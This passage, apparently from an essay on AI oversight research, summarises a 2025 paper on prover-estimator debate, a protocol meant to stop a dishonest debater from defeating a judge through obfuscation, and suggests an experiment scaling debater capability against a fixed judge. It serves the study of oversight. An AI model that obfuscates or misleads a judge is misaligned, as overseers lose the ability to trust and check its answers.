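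Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, so it no longer has to identify the false one. They proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computation than its opponent, provided that small changes in those probabilities do not change the answer. Only experiments can show how often real questions meet this condition. A useful experiment would be to keep the same judge, make the debaters more capable, and measure whether debate's advantage over a single adviser grows or shrinks.
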